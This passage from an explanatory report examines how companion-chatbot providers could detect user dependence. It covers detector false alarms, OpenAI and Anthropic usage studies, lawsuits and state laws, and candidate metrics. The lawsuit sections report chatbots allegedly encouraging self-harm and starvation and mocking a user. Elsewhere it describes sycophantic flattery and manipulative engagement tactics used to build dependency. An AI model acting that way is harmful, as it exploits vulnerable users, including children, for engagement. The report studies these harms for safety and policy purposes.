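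Role-play would also be difficult to handle in a live app. The researchers removed over a quarter of the transcripts by hand before testing, but a provider would have to recognise role-play automatically, or its detectors would flag every user playing a jealous lover.

### Why most alarms about rare behaviours would be false

Each test set contained one message with the behaviour for every four without it. Most of these behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, which lowers a detector's precision even if its false positive and false negative rates stay the same.

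Claims that the AI is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, which Nguyen and colleagues call exclusivity claims, are a good example. The best detector's F1 score of 0.957 would fit a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95, but this split is an assumption. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. In a test with 100 exclusivity claims and 400 other messages, the detector finds 95 of the claims.
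2. If those 95 make up 96% of its flags, it also raises about four false alarms.
3. Four false alarms in 400 messages is a false-positive rate of about 1%.
4. In the real conversations, 16 of the 12,726 user turns were exclusivity claims. The detector would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 126 of the other 12,710.
5. Only 15 of its 141 flags would be correct, a precision of about 11%.

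This estimate is rough because the test messages were not typical. Half of those without an exclusivity claim showed some other overreliance behaviour, compared with about a tenth of real messages. Precision in real conversations would be about 38% if all the false alarms came from that half, and about 6% if they all came from the other half. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating their test scores as estimates of precision in real use.

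A detector with a precision of 11% can still be useful. It would reduce 12,726 messages to 141 while keeping nearly all the real cases, and a slower, more careful model could check those 141. The second check would help less if both models tended to misclassify the same messages.

False alarms also accumulate in long relationships. If each message has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a user who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one. Someone like Ines, who talks to her companion for 20 hours a month, would almost certainly trigger the detector whether or not she relied on the app too much. Requiring five flags in 100 messages would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%. But the 16 real exclusivity claims came from five conversations, so at most two of them could have contained five claims, and the stricter rule would miss at least three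 of the five users.

How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive interventions require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic one. If a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, for instance, the chatbot could ask what they think before giving advice. Asking this unnecessarily takes a few seconds of the user's time, but mistakenly locking an isolated person out of a relationship that helps them could do real harm.

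### OpenAI's measurements

Only a small share of conversations with a general-purpose assistant are relevant to overreliance or harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and language about self-esteem. The other 20 checked for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had found something. This saved a lot of computing because most conversations had little emotional content.

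Here too, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs. The heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, as they did in the trial by Fang and colleagues. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations, though this may be because people choose voice for more personal conversations.

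Phang and colleagues checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples, but the results correlated with users' survey answers. Those answers are a useful check because they come from outside the conversations. The researchers present the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across many conversations, not to describe any one conversation precisely.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. A rate this low is hard to measure because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.15% of unaffected users would produce the same estimate even if nobody was affected.

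That month OpenAI also began treating emotional reliance as a safety risk. Clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. It introduced a test in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the new model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance in tests of its protections for under-18s.

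These tests score the chatbot's replies in unusually difficult conversations, so progress on them does not show that fewer users have become dependent. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes the conversations as close to a worst case, often very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. It distinguishes the tests from measurements of live use, which can show how common a problem is and whether it is growing. Regular figures on live use would be more valuable for detecting extraction than another test score.

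### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were "affective", meaning people sought advice, coaching, counselling, company or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) puts people seeking guidance on what to do next at roughly 6%. This is a different category, so the two figures do not show that emotional use has doubled.

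Users' language became slightly more positive during the affective conversations Anthropic examined. This may be because people describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later. Anthropic also did not link conversations from the same user, which it acknowledges made emotional dependency difficult to study.

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a more serious problem, disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Disempowerment occurs when an AI leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment and for conditions that might make it more likely, including attachment and dependency.

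Anthropic reported severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. A user with severe attachment might write "I don't know who I am without you". Some users with severe dependency asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first.

The ratings came within one level of a human's over 95% of the time. That is a loose standard, because there are only four levels and a detector could meet it while confusing "moderate" with "severe". The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The classifier for users who treat the AI as a master wrongly flagged users who made the AI call them "Master", as well as some conversations that only contained code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

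These rates are shares of conversations, not of users. Suppose the average user has 40 conversations in a month. If every severely attached user had just one conversation that showed it, a rate of 1 in 1,200 conversations would mean that about 1 in 30 users was affected. If all 40 of their conversations showed it, only 1 in 1,200 users would be affected. Both cases are consistent with the published figures, but they would call for very different responses.

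The research also compared the classifier's ratings with users' own. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A provider that relied on ratings would therefore miss the users who had not realised that anything was wrong.

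Claude is not designed for companionship and discourages romantic role-play, so these rates do not apply to companion apps. Replika and Character.AI users presumably show much more attachment, but no companion app company seems to have published a comparable analysis of its users' conversations.

### What a log leaves out

A user's life offline appears in a log only if they mention it. If Ines never mentions her new colleagues to her companion, she may have no friends, or she may prefer to talk about films. A user who confides a lot also gives a detector more evidence than a reserved user whose life is going equally badly. Differences in detected harm between two groups may therefore reflect how openly they talk.

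Spending data is usually in a separate billing system. The conversation might show Ines giving her companion a coat, but not that she has doubled her monthly budget or whether she can afford it.

Logs are least informative about people who leave. A user who stops writing may have made friends and no longer need the app, become bored with it, moved to a competitor, or become too unwell to write to anyone, and the log ends the same way in each case. Regret can also go unrecorded. *Who's in Charge?* treats its counts of actual disempowerment as a likely lower bound because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

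Many people also use more than one chatbot. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day on each of three apps spends two hours a day with AI, but looks like a moderate user to each provider. A user whose sessions on one app are getting shorter may be recovering from overreliance or shifting it to another app.

The main limitation of conversation logs is that they don't show how users would have fared without the AI. Logs can identify users who may need attention, but establishing net benefit would require other measures as well.

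### Detecting problems without reading everyone's diary

The conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated contained details of their mental health, sexuality and family conflicts, and described partners and relatives who had never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues limited the exposure by running open models on computers they controlled instead of sending the conversations to an outside company.

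A provider already holds its users' conversations, so the main question for those users is what new data it creates from them. Phang and colleagues used classifiers that produced only category labels, and they did not store the text for their study. But they linked the labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. Even without the conversations, a list of people labelled lonely or dependent would be very damaging if it leaked, and valuable to anyone who wanted to sell those people something.

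Anthropic's Clio system omits that detail to give users more privacy. A language model summarises the relevant behaviour in each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group without quoting anyone. Researchers see the descriptions and the counts. These can show that a problem exists or has become more common, but they cannot identify a particular user whose reliance is growing, which a provider would need to do to help that user.

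Deleting data involves a similar compromise, because it protects users from leaks but hides harm that develops slowly. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so to study trends over a year it had to use conversations that people had submitted with a rating. In that sample, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot tell whether use changed or only the kind of conversation that people chose to rate.

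Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance if providers keep the signals as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. This is a real risk because a detector of dependence would also be good at predicting who will renew a subscription. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping safety labels away from its advertising and product teams, deleting them after a fixed period and letting users see their own labels.

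Another option is to analyse conversations on the user's own device. The app could count signs of overreliance over several months and show the result only to the user, who would know whether it made sense. The detectors would have to become smaller first, because the version of Gemma 4 the researchers used has 31 billion parameters and would take up about 15 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, which is too much for most phones. Regulators and researchers also couldn't use private results to learn how common the problem was.

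Devices could report their results anonymously and with deliberate noise, a method called randomised response. Each device simulates a coin flip. On heads it reports truthfully whether its user shows signs of overreliance, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. No single report reveals much about its sender, but the combined reports can still be used to estimate how common these signs are across the whole group.

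Because the base rate is low, protecting privacy this way requires a very large number of users. If nobody were affected, one million phones would send about 250,000 yes reports. If 0.15% of users were affected, they would send about 250,750. Chance alone could easily move the total by 850 in either direction, so the difference would be undetectable. With 100 million phones, the difference would be 75,000 and the noise about 8,500, so the difference would be detectable. ChatGPT has that many users, but most companion apps do not.

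## Companion-app cases and legal duties to monitor

Providers rarely publish what their conversation logs contain, but lawsuits have made parts of some logs public, and users' reactions to sudden app changes have shown how attached some of them were. In the best-known cases, the families' accounts suggest that parents could see some warning signs and the provider could see others. Several laws now require providers to respond when users mention suicide, but very few require them to find out whether users are becoming dependent.

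### Grief after Replika's change and Soulmate's closure

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, began blocking erotic role-play, which it had advertised and sold to subscribers. Companions that had been affectionate for months started changing the subject. Users described grief and anger on Replika's main Reddit forum, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. Luka said it had never intended Replika for sexual conversation and wanted the app to be safe. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

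Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down at the end of September 2023 with little notice. The researcher Jaime Banks asked Soulmate users about losing their companions. Some were indifferent, some mourned as if a person had died, and some tried to recreate the companion in another app.

These accounts show that some users were deeply attached, but not how many. Grief, like the high price some users want for giving up chatbots, could reflect benefit, dependence or both, so it does not prove extraction.

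The two cases show that users' attachment may not become visible until the app changes. Before then, an attached user and a casual one might have visited equally often and paid the same subscription. A provider planning such a change could use its logs to estimate how many users would take it badly, and could test it on a small random group first.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a later lawsuit against the same company, summarises the signs that Garcia's suit described:

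| Alleged sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal and more time alone in his room, within one or two months of starting to use the app | His parents |
| Problems at school, and new diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder | His parents, school and clinicians |
| A $9.99 monthly subscription | The provider, and anyone who checked the payments |
| Suicidal thoughts expressed to a chatbot | The provider |
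| Journal entries about being unable to go a day without a character | Perhaps only Sewell |

His parents could see that he was withdrawing but not what he and the chatbot were saying, and the provider, which had the conversations, could not see how he was doing at school. The order of events suggests that the chatbot use may have contributed to his withdrawal, but a developing depression could explain both.

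The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023, filed a similar suit. Kentucky's complaint cites a *60 Minutes* report that she had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times in the app, which never alerted her parents. One flagged message could easily be a false alarm, but 55 from one child would justify human review even if half were errors. She chatted with 10 to 20 characters, so a system that examined each character's conversations separately could have missed how often she said it.

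The defendants in Garcia's case argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not legally a product, which matters because makers can be liable for defective products. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published by the app company Veisund, reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove those claims but did not decide whether they were true.

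The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew the case permanently on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company also ended that month. The docket does not give the terms of Garcia's settlement. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Because of the settlements, no trial in these cases will examine what the company had measured or when it knew that a user was at risk.

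### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Many passages of its complaint were blacked out, including some about the company's usage data. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the unredacted version the state filed in October. The newly revealed passages quote chatbots that allegedly insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, or encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. All the examples date from 2025.

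Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. If an investigator set out to provoke the chatbot, the conversation would show what it could write without showing what it had written to a customer. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children, but does not give every user's age.

The company did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the filing. It has said it prioritises safety, and in November 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Kentucky says children can get around this restriction by entering a false birthdate. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026), a technology reporter tried to reproduce the behaviour in October and could not. That result is mildly reassuring about the current app, but one person's test cannot show how it behaved a year earlier.

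The company did not need AI to detect one of the signals in the new passages. In March 2025, a user emailed its help centre to report that a chatbot had mocked them for having a mental illness and urged them to kill themselves. Only a small minority of users send complaints like this, but those who do have already identified the problem and report it directly to the provider.

Kentucky also alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including children under 13. The complaint cites published estimates of more than 20 million monthly users and 2 billion minutes of chat a month. That is about 100 minutes per user a month, or a little over three minutes a day. An average that low would look harmless to a product team even if a teenager were spending every evening on the app.

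Kentucky's central claim, that the company put engagement ahead of children's well-being, is close to an accusation of extraction. The public evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence about harmful replies. The complaint quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer as saying in 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". This shows haste, but not that the company knew users were getting nothing from the app and kept them there anyway. Stronger evidence would be an internal test in which a safer version reduced use and the company rejected it for that reason.

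### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company that loses money can still be extractive, because it can take time, money and data from a user who gets nothing back and still spend more than it earns.

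The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The new owner would receive existing users' chats. The transfer involves about 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to it and want the buyer to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises.

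The company replies that this is not a sale to a data broker, that users need their chat histories to continue, and that it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. It can keep that last promise only for the minors it has identified. If Kentucky is right about false birthdates, some children's chats would go to the buyer as adults' chats.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract the company filed in November, so any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

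A company that labels users as lonely or dependent to protect them could later have to sell those labels along with its other assets. But the same records may be the best evidence of how Character.AI affected children over several years. Destroying them would protect the children's privacy but make those effects harder to study.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

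*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide. The states also argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

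When OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025, it acknowledged that the update had flattered users. The claim that the company meant to create dependence is only an allegation. The eight suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are closer to a single accusation than to eight independent investigations.

OpenAI had more warning signs than any parent. Staff and outside critics had raised concerns, and the company had estimated how many users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A company that measures dependence therefore risks creating evidence that it knew about a problem.

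### Why cases cannot show how common a harm is

A well-documented case can establish that a harm is possible and show how it developed. If a user repeatedly told a chatbot about suicidal plans and nobody responded, then the provider's safeguards failed at least once, even if they usually work. But estimating how often such harm occurs requires knowing how many people used the app in the same way without being harmed, and how many would have been harmed even without the app.

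If 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, which is of the same order as the actual US rate, then about 100 of an app's 2 million teenage users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Some of them would have confided in a chatbot shortly before they died, and their logs would be terrible to read. If the app raised the rate by a fifth, there would be 20 more deaths, but no one could tell which 20 by reading individual logs. If it lowered the rate by a fifth, there would be 20 fewer, but the teenagers whose deaths it prevented would not appear in any lawsuit.

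The same caution applies to reports of benefit, such as those of the 30 students who credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt.

Lawsuits are also a skewed sample of harms. A case usually requires a severe injury, someone who finds the chats and a lawyer willing to take it on. Publicity prompts more suits, so a rising number of them does not show that harm is rising. One-sided extraction would seldom reach court, because someone like Ines, who gradually loses touch with her colleagues, has no obvious injury to sue over. The cases therefore provide evidence mainly about sudden catastrophes involving minors and very little about slow losses among adults.

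### What the law requires providers to do

Rules for companion chatbots contain three kinds of duty, and a provider can comply fully with one while doing nothing about the others.

| Rules | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | Handle crises | Detect dependence or limit engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always to known minors | Refer suicidal users to crisis services | Reminder to take a break every three hours, for known minors |
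| New York, companion law | At the start and every three hours | Detect suicidal statements and refer users | None |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | If users could mistake it for a human | Detect and respond to statements about self-harm | For minors, no manipulative techniques to prolong use |
| European Union, AI Act | Unless it is obvious | No specific duty | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
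| China, December 2025 draft | Yes, with reminders | A person takes over if a user threatens suicide | Assess dependence and intervene, remind users after two hours, and let them leave |

Disclosure is the easiest duty to check, but it has little to do with extraction. People who have used Replika for a year know that it is software. The three-hour reminders also depend on continuous use, so someone who talks to a chatbot for five separate 40-minute sessions in a day might never see a reminder, despite spending more than three hours with it.

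California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closest to requiring a count of crises. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them to report how many cases those methods miss.

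The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how well an app detects suicidal messages. Suppose users of two apps each send 10,000 suicidal messages in a year. One app detects 90% of them and reports 9,000 referrals, while the other detects 30% and reports 3,000. The first app would look three times as dangerous, even though it protects its users better. The total also doesn't show how many people were referred, so 55 warnings from one girl would look the same as one warning from each of 55 users.

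According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to undergo regular independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first. The number of detections has the same weakness as the number of referrals, but the number of times the chatbot raised the subject first would have measured the product's behaviour directly. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the final law "heavily watered down" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The governor vetoed a separate bill that, according to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, contained more substantial limits on chatbots.

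Connecticut comes closer to regulating dependence. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) became law in May, and its rules on AI companions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that operators must prevent chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged. These include encouraging isolation from family and friends and fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence", a term the law does not fully define. Because the rule covers what the chatbot does, an auditor could partly check compliance by testing how the app responds to a goodbye, without measuring how dependent any user has become.

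The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that wasted an hour of someone's time every evening for years would probably not meet that threshold.

China's internet regulator proposed the most direct duty to monitor users. Its draft rules on human-like AI services would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotion or addiction. They would also bar providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The final text may differ in detail. Providers might struggle to comply, because the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested missed two of the clearest signs of overreliance, and hours of use are a poor substitute.

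Ines is an adult who talks to her companion for about 40 minutes a day and has never mentioned suicide. Under SB 243, her provider would have no duty to notice that her use had risen, that she enjoyed it less or that she had lost her friends. Of the rules in the table, only the Chinese draft would have required anyone to assess whether she had become dependent.

Two regulators have used more general powers. One is Italy's data protection authority, which in February 2023 ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. The violations it found concerned the legal basis for using personal data, unclear privacy information and inadequate age checks, so the fine does not establish that Replika made anyone dependent.

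In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to supply information on matters such as how they earn money from engagement and how they test for and monitor harm to children. The inquiry is unusually relevant to extraction because it covers the provider's gain as well as the user's loss. Such an inquiry is not an accusation, and its findings help outsiders only if the agency publishes them.

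### Free speech, privacy and cost

Companies can argue that regulating what a chatbot writes restricts speech. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges need not follow it.

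Under the same distinction, a duty to report the number of crisis referrals is probably safer from legal challenge than a ban on "inappropriate emotional dependence." The number is a fact about the company's operations, whereas enforcing the ban may require a court to decide which affectionate sentences a chatbot is allowed to write.

The privacy objection to these duties is that they push providers to examine intimate conversations. ZwillGen, a US law firm, thinks SB 243 may lead operators to monitor users' messages and chatbots' replies in real time. The yearly reports are not allowed to contain personal information, but this doesn't protect users if the provider leaks or sells the data it has stored. Deleting safety labels early would protect users more.

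Rules for minors make this harder. California's strictest duties apply when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company has a reason not to find out. Connecticut's apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which removes that reason but encourages companies to infer every user's age from their conversations.

Cost matters most for small developers. SB 243 has no exemption for them, and a user injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000. That would be ten months' revenue for Seewa AI, the one-man app that earned about $100 a month. The Chinese draft required a formal security assessment only from larger services, such as those with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But a small app can harm the few people who use it, and its developer may have no trained staff. Lawmakers could reasonably exempt small companies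 from audits and yearly reports, but not from the duty to help a user who mentions suicide.

If measurement is voluntary, a provider that studies dependence may produce documents that a state later quotes against it, while a competitor that has not studied it has no such documents to hand over. A duty to measure dependence that applied to both would remove the competitor's advantage and let regulators compare companies, which they cannot do with one company's figures.

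## Metrics for monitoring and how each can mislead

Research on chatbots, social media and companion apps suggests at least nine metrics that companies could use to assess dependence, whether a regulator requires them to or they choose to. Each captures part of one-sided value extraction, but each can also flag a user who is doing well, and a provider could improve its score on any of them without treating users better.

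### Nine candidate metrics

The first table gives a formula for each metric. "Published" means researchers have already measured something very similar with chatbots. "Adapted" means the metric changes a published measure or applies it in a new setting. "New" means the metric is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed, and who holds them | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
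| Gap between wanting and liking | Weekly change in wanting − weekly change in liking | Regular ratings, from the user | Adapted from Kirk and colleagues |
| Activity after a goodbye | Messages after the app's usual reply − messages after a neutral reply | Conversation logs, from the provider | Published by De Freitas and colleagues |
| Time and spending above plan | (Actual − planned) ÷ planned | The plan, from the user; hours and payments, from the provider | Adapted from research on social media limits |
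| Purchases after an emotional appeal | Purchases per user with appeals − purchases per user without them | Conversations and billing records, from the provider | New |
| Change in in-person contact | Hours with people this month − hours in a typical month before the app | A diary or survey, from the user | Adapted from Zhao and colleagues |
| Trend in overreliance behaviours | Share of messages showing them this month − share in the first month | Conversation logs, from the provider | Adapted from Nguyen and colleagues |
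| Distress when access stops | Distress during an interruption − usual distress | A short survey, from the user; outage times, from the provider | Adapted from research on app changes |
| Later regret | Share of choices the user would not repeat, asked a week later | A delayed survey, from the user | New |
| Ease of leaving | Steps to cancel and delete ÷ steps to join | A test account, which anyone can open | Adapted from app audits |

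The second table shows how far to trust each metric.

| Metric | Strength of evidence | Likely false alarm | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between wanting and liking | Moderate: a trial linked it to warmer chatbots, but not to later harm | Novelty fades while a useful bond deepens | Ask about enjoyment only after good conversations |
| Activity after a goodbye | Strong for brief encounters, none for long relationships | The usual reply contains a safety check | Put the hook before the goodbye, or in a notification an hour later |
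| Time and spending above plan | Moderate for phones, none for chatbots | The user is ill, or planned a treat | Suggest a generous plan at sign-up |
| Purchases after an emotional appeal | None yet | Users enjoy giving presents as part of the story | Classify appeals as ordinary conversation |
| Change in in-person contact | Moderate: contact rose in a randomised break from AI | The user has moved house or has exams | Count brief or online contact |
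| Trend in overreliance behaviours | Weak: detectors work in tests, but nobody has validated the trend | The user has become more open, or has started a role-play | Train the chatbot to change the subject when users express dependence |
| Distress when access stops | Moderate for online communities, weak for individuals | The app was giving real help | Send the survey after access returns |
| Later regret | Weak: one experiment on book purchases | The user is embarrassed about having an AI companion | Have the character ask the question |
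| Ease of leaving | Strong on the product, none on users' welfare | An extra step prevents accidental deletion | Make leaving quick, then send pleas to return |

The gap between wanting and liking comes closest to describing a relationship going wrong, but it is noisy for any one person. Kirk and colleagues had up to 20 ratings of liking from each participant but only four of wanting, which is too few for a reliable trend. They therefore used a statistical model that pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average. The wanting question does seem to measure something real. Participants who chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot rated their sadness at parting at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 among those who skipped the goodbye.

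Time above plan should be measured from logs rather than memory, because self-reports can show a drop in use that logs don't confirm. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had stayed off AI for 14 days reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the one-day group. But ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records were noisy and left out other AI products, so a real drop is possible.

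Distress after a change to an AI platform is ambiguous, since it can reflect benefit as well as dependence. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 disruptive changes across 19 AI platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, using posts from Reddit communities devoted to those platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after a change. Several of these effects were larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, apart from shutdowns and loss of access, the study included only changes that users had visibly objected to, so it was more likely to find distress. Community averages also cannot identify which users were dependent.

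*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable, but reports that outages did not distress everyone. The study found that a better sign of dependence was whether the chatbot had displaced things such as sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

### Why no single metric is enough

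Extraction requires both a continuing gain for the provider and no net benefit for the user. Some metrics track how a product treats people, such as whether users stay active after saying goodbye, whether they buy something after an appeal, and how easily they can leave. These can show that users are under pressure, but not that they are worse off. Other metrics track the users themselves, such as their in-person contact, distress and regret, but these can change for reasons unrelated to the app.

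If one alarm is enough to flag someone, adding more metrics increases the number of unaffected users who are flagged. A monitor could calculate six of the nine metrics for a single person (the other three describe the product). If each wrongly flagged 10% of unaffected users, and the errors were independent, 47% would trigger at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms would reduce the share flagged to 11%.

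The errors in these metrics will not be fully independent, because an illness can increase someone's app use, keep them away from friends and make an outage more upsetting. Two warning signs are more convincing when they come from different sources, for example when the logs show rising hours of use and the user says she wants to cut down.

A combined score would be hard to act on. Nguyen and colleagues advise against merging overreliance behaviours into one number, because depending on an AI for comfort, deferring to its judgement and avoiding other people are different problems. A user who defers too much might need the chatbot to ask for her opinion first, but that would not help a user who has stopped seeing friends.

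### Questionnaires for chatbot dependence

A questionnaire would be simpler than nine metrics, and psychologists have written many. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven. The table lists five of the better-known ones.

| Scale | Questions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, loss of control, impaired functioning |
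| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Excessive trust, compulsive consultation, difficulty coping without AI |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood modification, negative effects |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI Scale | 6 | Addictive use, with questions adapted from a social media scale |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Reliance for tasks and reliance for a relationship |

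Researchers call scales like these "validated" in a narrow sense. For example, *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among Chinese college students, the questions fell into the four expected groups and gave consistent results. This shows that the scale measures something stable, but not that people with high scores are worse off because of a chatbot.

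Providers also can't check the scores against a diagnosis, because neither of the two main psychiatric manuals recognises chatbot addiction as a disorder. Vasiliu considers the line between heavy and problematic use unclear. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. A provider using it to flag "dependent" users would have to invent a threshold.

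Most of the scales borrow from research on other addictions. A common model lists six signs: an activity dominates someone's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and resumes after attempts to quit. Some of these signs suit companion apps badly. For example, changing someone's mood is often the purpose of the product.

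A total score on a questionnaire about problematic use can mislead because it gives equal weight to statements that differ in how strongly they suggest harm. The appendix to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, prints one such questionnaire. One statement reads "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety", which could describe a person who is coping well. Another is about trying to cut down and failing, which is much closer to harm.

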